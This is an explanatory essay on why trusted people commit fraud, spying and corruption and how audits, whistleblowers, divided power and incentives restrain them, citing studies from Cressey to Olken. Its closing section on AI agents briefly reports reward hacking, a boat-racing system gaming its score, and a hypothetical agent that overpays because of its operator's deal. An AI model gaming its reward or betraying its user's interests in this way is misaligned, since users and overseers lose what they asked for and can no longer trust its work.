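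Laatsch was 28 when he was arrested, younger than most recent spies, but otherwise he fits Herbig's figures well. He volunteered, received no money and acted mainly out of political anger. The government he attacked in his email had taken office only weeks before he wrote it, and more than five years after the DIA hired him, so his first background investigation could hardly have found that grievance. An automated search of police and credit records wouldn't have found it either. A rule requiring a second person to be present when anyone handles the most sensitive files might have stopped him from copying them, regardless of his politics.

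## Why do trusted employees and companies commit fraud, and how are they caught?

Aldrich Ames was short of money, had secrets he could sell and, by his own account, meant to sell them only once. The sociologist Donald Cressey had heard similar stories from embezzlers more than thirty years earlier. For *Other People's Money* (1953), he interviewed 133 prisoners who had accepted a position of financial trust in good faith and later abused it. He concluded that three things had come together in every case:

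1. The embezzler had a financial problem that he felt he couldn't tell anyone about, such as a gambling debt.
2. He realized that he could solve it secretly by misusing his position.
3. He found a way of describing the act that let him go on thinking of himself as trustworthy. Often he told himself that he was borrowing the money.

Accountants later shortened this list to pressure, opportunity and rationalization, and called it the fraud triangle. Cressey thought the rationalization came before the theft and made it possible. If so, an employer takes away one of the easier excuses by saying plainly that borrowing from the till is stealing.

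The main objection to the triangle is that it fits any case after the fact. Cressey revised his theory whenever a prisoner didn't fit it, until it covered them all. He had no comparison group of people who had a secret debt, access to money and a ready excuse but didn't steal, so he couldn't tell how much these things raise the risk of theft. The shortened version is even looser, because "pressure" can mean greed or a sales target as well as a debt, everyone who stole must have had an opportunity, and most people who are caught have an excuse. An employer therefore can't use the triangle to predict who will steal.

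### What fraud examiners see

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical scheme ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. A fifth of the cases cost $1 million or more.

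Vetting would have stopped few of these people, since 88% had never faced a fraud charge or conviction. Employers had run background checks on 64% of them before hiring, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. Some records may be clean only because an earlier employer didn't report a fraud. Victims referred just 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 35% of those who didn't said they feared bad publicity.

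Investigators also reported that 84% of the perpetrators showed at least one of 20 warning signs. The most common were living beyond their means (39%) and financial difficulties (29%). But there is no comparison group of honest employees, just as there is none for the debts and divorces of spies. With 20 possible signs, many honest employees would show at least one. If each sign had an independent 5% chance of appearing in an honest person, 64% of honest people would show at least one.

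Almost half of the cases involved collusion. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two people and $324,000 with three or more. The larger groups' schemes typically lasted no longer, so they took money faster. Accomplices can get around the separation of duties, which may explain part of the difference. But some large frauds need several people, so the figures don't show that adding accomplices makes the loss six times larger.

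Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. External auditors detected no more than 3% of the frauds, although they checked the accounts of 83% of the organizations.

These cases aren't a random sample of fraud. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations with a reasonably certain culprit. This leaves out the examiners' smaller cases, so the median loss is probably too high even for detected frauds. The sample also excludes undetected frauds. If schemes that colleagues can't see usually stay hidden, tips will seem more effective at catching fraud than they are.

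The same problem affects the evidence on prevention. Organizations that held surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 for those that didn't, and their frauds lasted half as long. Surprise audits may well work, but organizations that hold them are often larger and have many other controls. Organizations with a code of conduct also had half the median loss of those without one, and the code alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

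Better detection can lower the median known loss without saving anyone money. Suppose three companies with surprise audits lose $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 to fraud, and three companies without them lose the same amounts. If the audits uncover all three frauds, the first group's median known loss is $100,000. If the second group never notices its smallest fraud, its median known loss is $300,000.

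Fraud training is linked to a much smaller increase in tips than ACFE's report claims. The report says employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who did so had received training and 29% hadn't. But 67% of the organizations trained their employees, so trained staff would have supplied about two-thirds of the tips even if training made no difference. Allowing for that, organizations with training produced such tips at about 1.2 times the rate of the others.

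### How much corporate fraud stays hidden?

Frauds that companies commit against investors are also hard to count. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the share that goes undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients soon had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched those companies for similar fraud.

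The researchers looked for misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, and made two assumptions:

- Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies.
- The extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients.

If both are true, the share of former Andersen clients caught is the real rate of fraud for everyone, and

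chance of detection = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, if 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies were caught, the normal chance of detection would be one in three. The actual estimate is 33%, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. In an average year from 1998 to early 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud (misleading investors about something important) and were later caught. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives a true rate of about 10%, with a range of 7% to 14%.

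Two comparisons support the first assumption, despite Andersen's reputation after Enron. From 1998 to 2000, its clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies on any of eight measures. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had presumably faded, the two groups had similar rates of detected misconduct. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, because some frauds would have escaped the scrutiny. If so, the normal chance of detection is even lower than one in three.

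A more serious problem is that the one-third figure comes mainly from companies that had to correct their accounts. A correction doesn't prove fraud, and a nervous new auditor might have demanded changes that another would not. When Dyck and colleagues applied the method to securities-fraud lawsuits, they got a 47% chance of detection, which implies that about 7% of companies were committing fraud. They prefer the one-third figure because new auditors would have missed some kinds of securities fraud, such as concealed price-fixing. On either figure, more than half of the fraud stayed hidden. The lawsuits also involved alleged frauds that companies settled out of court, so nobody had proved an intent to deceive.

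### Who speaks up, and what does it cost them?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's leadership exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, only 7%.

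Employees often learn about a fraud just by doing their jobs, while an outsider has to search for it. But speaking up often harms their careers. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. More than a third of employee whistleblowers hid their identities. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in some other way.

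A reward can make up for some of this. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, so there was no sign that rewards encouraged baseless accusations. The comparison includes only 27 employee whistleblowers, and healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies.

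The SEC has run its own reward program since 2011. Whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The commission awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) and a little over $60 million to 48 people in 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). The average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million.

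The SEC's whistleblower program received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, though two people sent 12,000 of them (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026*, 2026). The SEC rejected all 24 award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). By August, total payments were running slightly ahead of the previous year, but the average award was at a record low (Wang, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, 2026).

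A few large cases can change a year's total, so the drop doesn't prove that the program is failing. But an employee deciding whether to report faces an uncertain reward that may take years to arrive, and her career can suffer immediately.

### Wells Fargo's false accounts

A whistleblower achieves little if the people she tells don't want to act. Managers at Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, knew about the false accounts for years.

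Wells Fargo wanted each household to hold eight of its products and pressed branches to meet daily sales targets. In April 2017, its independent directors published an investigation of what had gone wrong. They found that some managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Managers ranked branches and bankers against each other, and people who fell behind feared for their jobs.

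Some bankers responded by opening accounts without customers' permission. They moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look genuine, or invented email addresses so that customers wouldn't find out. As multitasking theory predicts, the bankers put their effort into what the bank measured.

Targets like these can draw in people who would never have thought of cheating. Suppose ten bankers can each honestly sell 10 accounts a month, and the target is 12. One fakes two accounts to meet the target. The manager takes this as proof that the target is realistic and tells the other nine to try harder. If the branch fires its weakest sellers, it loses honest bankers first. And if it bases next year's target on this year's sales, the fake accounts push the target up.

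Cressey's original theory doesn't fit these bankers well. Their problem wasn't secret, since everyone in the branch had the same targets, and much of the pressure came from their employer. The looser fraud triangle fits only because "pressure" can mean almost anything.

In 2004 an internal investigator warned the bank that suspected cases of sales cheating had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. He wrote that employees felt they couldn't meet their sales goals without cheating. He recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, but it kept them for another twelve years. The Los Angeles Times described the pressure and the false accounts in 2013. Some employees who complained lost their jobs. In 2017 the US Labor Department ordered the bank to rehire Claudia Ponce de Leon, a branch manager it had dismissed in 2011 after she reported false accounts, and to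 pay her about $577,500.

The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for improper sales practices. John Stumpf, the chief executive, was reassured that only about 1% of staff lost their jobs over it each year. But the bank kept its sales targets, and other employees went on opening false accounts. If a few dishonest people had been the cause, dismissing them should have largely stopped this. Most branch employees were never caught cheating, so the pressure may not have affected everyone equally, though some cheating no doubt went unnoticed.

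The bank agreed to the $185 million in penalties in September 2016 and abolished the branch sales targets soon afterwards. It later estimated that staff might have opened as many as 3.5 million unauthorized accounts. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, barred it from growing larger, a restriction that lasted until June 2025. In 2020 the bank paid another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. Stumpf paid a $17.5 million fine and accepted a lifetime ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

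## Can institutions work when officeholders are dishonest?

Wells Fargo employees opened false accounts for years because the people who could have stopped them had reasons not to. Governments face a larger version of this problem because ministers and police chiefs often control the investigators who might catch them.

One answer is to design a government as if everyone in it were dishonest. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is "a knave" who acts only from private interest. If the rules make even a knave's greed serve the public, the public is safe whoever holds office. Without such rules, the public depends on its rulers' good will, which the maxim's supporters considered no security at all.

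Hume called the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave true in politics but false in fact, and gave two reasons for the difference. Concern for their honour restrains most people, but a politician can be sure that his own party will approve of whatever helps it, and he soon learns to ignore the other side. The second reason is that an assembly decides by majority, so if self-interest sways 51 members out of 100, the assembly acts as if it had no honest members.

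James Madison used similar reasoning in *The Federalist 51*, in February 1788, to defend the proposed American Constitution. He thought that elections were the main control on government, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". Each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the other branches' members or setting their pay. Its members also need the power to resist the other branches and a personal motive to use it. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who wants power will defend the Senate's rights because his own power depends on them.

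### When does dividing power help?

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) uses a formal model to show that dividing power protects voters only under certain conditions. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a ruler could steal up to 100 a year, and voters can punish him only by removing him at the next election. He values each year's takings at 0.8 of the previous year's. Stealing 20 every year is then worth 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100, the same as stealing 100 at once and losing office. Voters can hold him to 20 by threatening to remove him if he takes more. If they allowed him less than 20, he would do better to steal the 100 and lose office.

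Now suppose a president and a legislature can each take money from the same treasury without the other's consent. If each steals *r* a year, either could instead take the 100 − *r* that the other leaves and lose office. To prevent that, voters must let each take enough that 5 × *r* = 100 − *r*. That comes to about 17 each, or 33 in total. Dividing power this way makes voters worse off. In a related working paper, *Separation of powers and accountability*, the same economists call this a common pool problem.

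Separating powers between two bodies helps if both must agree and their interests conflict. Suppose the president sets the level of taxes and the legislature decides how to spend the money. If the legislature would pocket any surplus, the president gains nothing from high taxes and may lose office over them, so he keeps them low, which leaves the legislature less to steal. Each body also has a reason to tell voters what the other is doing.

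The protection disappears if the legislature can secretly offer the president half the surplus, because then he wants high taxes too. Party loyalty can have a similar effect without a bribe. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that Congress and the president check each other mainly when different parties control them. A senator may care more about his party's success than about the Senate's powers, a possibility missing from Madison's argument.

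Britain's House of Commons controlled public money and could have used that control to take every other power from the king. Hume thought it held back because the king could offer jobs to its members, so most of them would have lost by weakening him. Critics called this corruption, but Hume thought it protected the constitution.

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) argues that checks can also make politicians cheaper to bribe. A president who can already steal 20 a year while pursuing the policies he likes won't change those policies for a bribe of 5, but one who can't steal anything might. Where a rich minority is good at buying politicians, poor voters may therefore prefer to let the president steal so that the rich can't bribe him.

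Acemoglu and colleagues offer this as one reason Latin American voters have approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents, with 72% of the vote in Venezuela in 1999 and 64% in Ecuador in 2008. The votes fit the theory, but many voters may simply have liked Hugo Chávez and Rafael Correa and distrusted their opponents.

### Two signatures and two keys

Organizations divide power on a smaller scale by separating duties. Barings, a British bank, failed to do this when it let Nick Leeson both trade in Singapore and run the office that recorded his trades. He could therefore hide his losses, which reached £827 million and bankrupted the bank in February 1995.

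Suppose one employee in twenty would steal. If a payment needs only one person's signature, there is a 5% chance that the signer is a thief. If it needs two, and the employer picks the signers at random, the chance that both are thieves is 0.25%. In an office where half the staff would steal, that chance rises to 25%. In either office, a thief who can choose his partner has much better odds than one whose partner is picked at random.

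Almost half of the frauds in the fraud examiners' survey involved collusion. Employers can make collusion harder by rotating staff, so that a thief can't rely on a partner he has known for years. In a laboratory experiment published in 2004, the economist Klaus Abbink found less bribery when players met a new partner each round than when they kept the same one.

The American armed forces use a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A prompt launch also requires a second crew in another centre and codes that the crews don't hold. An officer who wanted to start a war would therefore have to persuade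 at least three others and obtain the codes.

The rule relies on officers reporting one another. In 2014 the Air Force announced that dozens of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests, or had known about the cheating and kept quiet. An officer who helps a friend cheat on a test wouldn't necessarily help him launch a missile without authorization, but if officers don't report small breaches, the Air Force is less likely to notice an unreliable officer before he does something worse.

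A second person can also fail without being dishonest. The political scientist Scott Sagan has warned that people may take less care when they know somebody else is checking too. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles first, but for about a day and a half nobody noticed the warheads were missing.

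The two-person rule doesn't apply to the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Other officials confirm that the order came from him, but they have no formal veto.

### Do rules for knaves produce knaves?

Frey (1997) objected in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* that laws designed for cheats can destroy everyone else's good will. Bowles (2008) repeated the warning in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* and supported it with experiments, including one in which Colombian villagers behaved more selfishly after the experimenters introduced fines.

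Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, looked for the effect in Switzerland, where some cantons let citizens vote directly on many laws and others leave nearly everything to elected representatives. Using data from 1965, 1970 and 1978, they estimated that the share of income taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons in the most directly democratic ones and 4 points above it in the most purely representative ones. The likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine had no clear effect on how much they concealed.

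Switzerland has only 26 cantons, and they differ in language, religion and much else, so the gap may not come from their constitutions. The international comparison in *Trusting Constitutions* is even weaker. Frey and colleagues say that distrustful tax systems deduct tax directly from people's income. They class the American system as trusting, although American employers have deducted income tax from wages since 1943.

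Defenders of Hume's maxim can reply that Frey agrees with much of it. He accepts that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, and the referendums he recommends are a check on politicians. He seems to disagree with Hume mainly about which checks to use.

The evidence on crowding out also comes mostly from ordinary people, while political office attracts people who want power and rewards those who are good at keeping it. Strict rules can even protect a politician's honesty. For example, a law that bars a minister from awarding contracts to her relatives spares her from having to refuse her brother herself.

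Frey's side has a stronger case where the inspectors are the problem. In Punjab, Pakistan, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues gave randomly chosen government purchasing officers more freedom from the officials who approved their spending. They reported in 2021 that the officers with more freedom paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the approving officials tended to delay purchases. Hume's maxim applies to inspectors too, so an added inspector may also be dishonest.

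### What do audits achieve?

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested government audits in Indonesia, where officials had ample opportunity to bribe auditors. Olken studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to build a gravel road with government money, typically about $8,800. Each village normally had a 4% chance of being audited. Before construction began, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that an audit was certain.

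Olken measured theft as the difference between what officials claimed to have spent on the roads and his team's estimate of what the roads had cost. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and the team asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Since some sand and gravel is always lost in building, the engineers also built test roads to estimate these losses, so that they wouldn't be counted as theft.

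On average, 24% of the money was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in the audited villages. Officials there also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so they may have partly replaced theft with favouritism.

Officials who were sure to be audited could still escape punishment, because the auditors mostly found procedural faults rather than proof of theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. But the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, so officials risked embarrassment in front of their neighbours. The experiment covered only one project in each village. If audits became routine, officials would have more time to learn how to fool or bribe the auditors.

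Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Sending out hundreds of invitations in each village raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure significantly reduced the missing money on average. The invitations did reduce theft from wages, perhaps because workers knew what they had earned and wanted to be paid. They had no effect on missing materials, where any one villager had little to gain from checking. Comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which stopped village leaders from directing the forms to their supporters.

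Evidence on what happens after auditors leave comes from Brazil, where the federal government chooses municipalities by lottery and audits how they spend federal money. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so nearly 300 were repeats. Because the lottery decided which municipalities had been audited before, researchers could compare those being audited again with those being audited for the first time.

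Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit in Brazil reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. Olken found a much larger effect in Indonesia, where the missing share fell by 8 percentage points from about 28%, a cut of more than a quarter. But the Indonesian officials knew an audit was coming, while the Brazilian officials had already been audited.

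The lottery makes the estimated 8% drop in corruption credible, although audited mayors may also hide it better the next time. The cause is less certain. Avis and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution, but they infer this from their model of how politicians decide, not directly from the lottery.

### Who pays the auditor?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations might lose clients. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year test of a different arrangement in 473 factories. They randomly chose half the factories, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central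 fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

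The researchers changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so the trial can't show which change mattered most. But some firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which shows that the lying depended heavily on the auditors' incentives.

Increasing inspections alone had much less effect. In another Gujarat trial, published in 2018, the same four economists more than doubled how often the regulator inspected a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator issued more citations but did not impose costly penalties more often, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

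A trial published in 2025 addressed both measurement and penalties. Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Anant Sudarshan studied about 300 factories in Surat, also in Gujarat, whose chimneys had meters that sent readings straight to the regulator. Half the factories, chosen at random, had to hold tradable permits for the particulates they emitted. They cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the other half, and nearly all held enough permits. Both groups had meters, so better measurement alone can't explain the difference. With permits, the readings determined what a factory had to pay, which left inspectors less to negotiate over.

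### Do higher salaries reduce bribery?

In 1996, the city government of Buenos Aires began comparing the prices its public hospitals paid for basic supplies. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2003) found that these prices fell by 15% in the first nine months of the crackdown. They then rose as the scrutiny seemed to ease, but stayed 10% lower than before the crackdown.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky also compared hospitals whose purchasing officers earned different salaries. Pay made no difference at the height of the crackdown, when corrupt buyers could expect to be caught. Later, when the chance of being caught was moderate, buyers who earned 10% more paid at least 2% less for supplies. This is what the theory of a job worth keeping predicts, because a good salary deters bribery only if the official might lose it. But hospitals didn't set salaries at random, and better-paid buyers may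 have been better at bargaining.

Ghana doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribery on its roads. Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang (2015) used records from more than 2,100 long-distance truck trips to compare the Ghanaian police with other officials in Ghana and with police in neighbouring countries who had received no such raise. After the raise, the Ghanaian police tried harder to collect bribes and took more money from drivers in total.

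The two results are compatible, since Ghana raised pay without making dismissal for bribery much more likely. That explains why the raise might do nothing, but not why bribery got worse. Officers may have decided that their new status entitled them to more, or their superiors and relatives may have demanded a larger share. The trucking data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Salaries also affect who applies for a job. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) had students in Bangalore, India, roll dice in private and report the results. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. Government nurses did the same task, and those who reported suspiciously high rolls were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Choosing the most able applicants wouldn't have solved the problem, because able students cheated about as much as the rest.

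Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark, where students who reported their dice rolls more honestly were more likely to want public jobs. The dishonest students cared more about money and preferred the better-paid private sector. The researchers concluded that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants there.

Both studies asked students what jobs they wanted, and many will have ended up in other jobs. Still, the results suggest that a government's reputation for corruption or honesty can sustain itself, because people who want bribes are drawn to a government known for them and put off by one known for modest pay and honest work.

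### Diplomats and parking tickets

Officials in Denmark and India face different penalties and expectations, so comparing their behavior at home can't separate the effects of norms from those of enforcement. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found a setting where the penalties were the same. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking tickets. Over about five years, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million.

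Diplomats from Kuwait had about 250 unpaid tickets each per year, the most of any country, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. In general, diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt left more tickets unpaid. They seem to have kept to their home countries' norms in a city where nobody could make them pay.

In late 2002, New York began taking away the diplomatic number plates of cars with more than three unpaid parking tickets, and new unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. Norms had explained much of the difference between diplomats when there was no penalty, but nearly all of them changed their behaviour once there was a credible one.

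Diplomats are an elite, and parking by a fire hydrant is very different from selling a government contract. Some foreign ministries may also have disciplined staff who embarrassed them, in which case the diplomats with clean records still faced some enforcement. New York's solution depended on city officials who were willing to take away the plates.

### When everyone expects corruption

Most anti-corruption reforms treat corruption as a problem between a principal and an agent, and assume that an honest principal will use better information and stronger penalties. The political scientists Anna Persson, Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell argued in 2013 that many countries have no such principals. People they interviewed in Kenya and Uganda said that corruption was wrong but that refusing to take part made little sense when everyone else was corrupt. Under these conditions, the ministers and judges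 who should enforce the rules are themselves part of the system, and they already know what more audits would reveal.

Suppose an official can gain 10 by taking a bribe, and would lose 40 if a colleague reported him. Honest colleagues notice and report half of all bribes, and corrupt colleagues report none. If *s* is the share of bribes that honest colleagues are in a position to see, he stays honest when

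40 × 0.5 × *s* > 10

so *s* must be more than one half. If 80% of his colleagues are honest, a bribe has an expected cost of 16 and he refuses it. If only 20% are honest, the expected cost is 4 and he takes it. The same person, with the same conscience and the same laws, behaves differently in the two offices. A small reform that raises the honest share from 20% to 30% achieves nothing lasting, because bribes still pay and the new honest officials have reason to give up.

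Expectations can be hard to change. In an experiment in Lagos, Nigeria, reported in 2022, Nic Cheeseman and Caryn Peiffer had residents read anti-corruption messages and play a game with real money in which they could pay a bribe. The messages mostly did not make residents less willing to pay, and made some more willing, perhaps by reminding them how common corruption was. Peiffer and Heather Marquette have argued that the collective trap is only part of the explanation, since people often pay bribes to solve practical problems, such as getting a child into hospital.

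Hong Kong escaped this trap, or a similar one. In the early 1970s, bribery was routine in its police force, and the police investigated their own corruption. In June 1973, Peter Godber, a chief superintendent under investigation for his unexplained wealth, used his police pass to get through the airport and fled to Britain. After public protests, the colonial governor, Murray MacLehose, set up the Independent Commission Against Corruption in February 1974, which reported to him and not to the police. The commission brought Godber back, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

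The commission could investigate officials who lived beyond their salaries, and the law required them to explain where the money had come from, so it didn't have to wait for a colleague to report them. In the example above, suppose an outside agency adds 30 percentage points to the chance that a corrupt official loses his 40. Even where only 20% of his colleagues are honest, his expected loss from taking a bribe is now 16, so he refuses it. As others do the same, honest officials become the majority, and the office can stay honest with less outside pressure.

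But threatening all corrupt officials at once can unite them against the enforcers. In October 1977, thousands of police officers protested against the commission, and some broke into its offices and attacked its staff. MacLehose then granted an amnesty for most offences committed before that year. Many corrupt officers kept their money, but they had less reason to fight the commission and more to lose by taking new bribes.

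Bribery in the police declined sharply over the following years. Hong Kong scored 74 out of 100 in the 2024 edition of Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, ranking 17th among 180 countries and territories. The commission probably deserves much of the credit, though we can't know what would have happened without it, and the city also grew much richer, which may have helped.

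Hong Kong's experience suggests that enforcement can work even after people have come to expect corruption. It doesn't refute Anna Persson and her colleagues, because Hong Kong had a principal from outside the system. MacLehose answered to London, and his position didn't depend on the police or on local politicians who shared in the bribes. Many governments have since set up similar commissions, often under the control of the politicians the commissions would need to investigate, and few have been as successful.

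## Which of these mechanisms could make AI systems trustworthy?

Companies increasingly delegate work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks, such as writing software or placing orders, with little supervision. They are usually built on language models like those behind chatbots. The company can't watch every step, so it has much the same problem as the tennis club with its treasurer. Economists and lawyers have asked whether the same remedies would help.

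### Instructions always have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts with contracts between people. A complete contract would specify what the agent must do and what she would earn in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything and some of what matters can't be proved in court. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

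AI developers have the same difficulty with reward functions, the rules that score a system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the same few targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable.

People cope with the gaps in their contracts because the contracts also contain implied terms. Suppose a worker earns a fixed sum for every box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

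Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems must be able to consult the laws and norms around them, as a human worker does. A fixed list of values wouldn't be enough, because how much something matters can depend on the situation. Suppose a robot carrying boxes across a room would get there faster by knocking over a vase. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, people may not mind losing the vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred.

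Language models have come closer to this than the robot has, since they learn from huge amounts of human writing and can usually say what most people would think of a broken vase. They still miss local rules. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. The paper recommends that developers borrow from social norms, economics and law, but argues that this isn't enough unless the people affected help decide what a model should aim at. Models, like professors of ethics, can also know a norm without following it.

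Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has its own ways of filling gaps. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes two. The first is implied authority, which lets an agent do whatever she reasonably understands the task to require. If her principal tells her to send a document overnight for up to $100, she can choose the courier, but if she spends $150, she may owe him the extra $50.

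The second is the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit and not her own. The principal then doesn't have to list every way she might cheat him. Riedl and Desai point out that an AI agent can fail this duty without the user noticing. Suppose a user asks for an item costing less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys the $450 one because the company that runs it has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the law of agency and could face a financial penalty. A court can't fine software, so a duty of loyalty would have to bind the company that runs it.

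Loyalty also needs limits. Riedl and Desai note that a principal's authority never overrides the law, and an AI agent that served its user loyally in everything would be as dangerous as a soldier who obeyed every order.

### No childhood and no savings

The tools that societies use to make people trustworthy depend on facts so familiar that hardly anyone mentions them. A club's treasurer, for example, has one body and one name, and she could lose her savings, friends and career. She also spent about twenty years growing up among people who corrected her, and the club can't undo or repeat that upbringing.

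A developer can do things to an AI model that no employer can do to a treasurer. It can run thousands of copies of the model at once and delete them an hour later. It can retrain the model if it behaves badly. It can also put the model in the same situation a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, and read the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, match economists' remedies for hidden information and hidden action to the steps a company takes to adopt a model. The company can screen a model with standard tests and deliberate attacks, and monitor it by checking its output. Developers can signal quality by publishing a model card, which describes a model and how it performed in tests. But a model card may be biased because the seller writes it. Integrity tests for job applicants,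 for example, looked considerably better in their publishers' own studies than in other studies.

Pay is harder to apply to AI systems, and the word "reward" can mislead. A saleswoman can spend her bonus, but in reinforcement learning, the method used to train the boat-racing system, the reward is a score that the training software uses to adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This kind of training is more like bringing up a child than paying an employee, and it can teach bad habits as well as good ones.

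Some of the economics of pay still applies to AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that if developers can measure a self-driving car's speed but not its courtesy to other drivers, they may do better to reward speed only weakly. Holmström and Milgrom gave the same advice about teachers and test scores.

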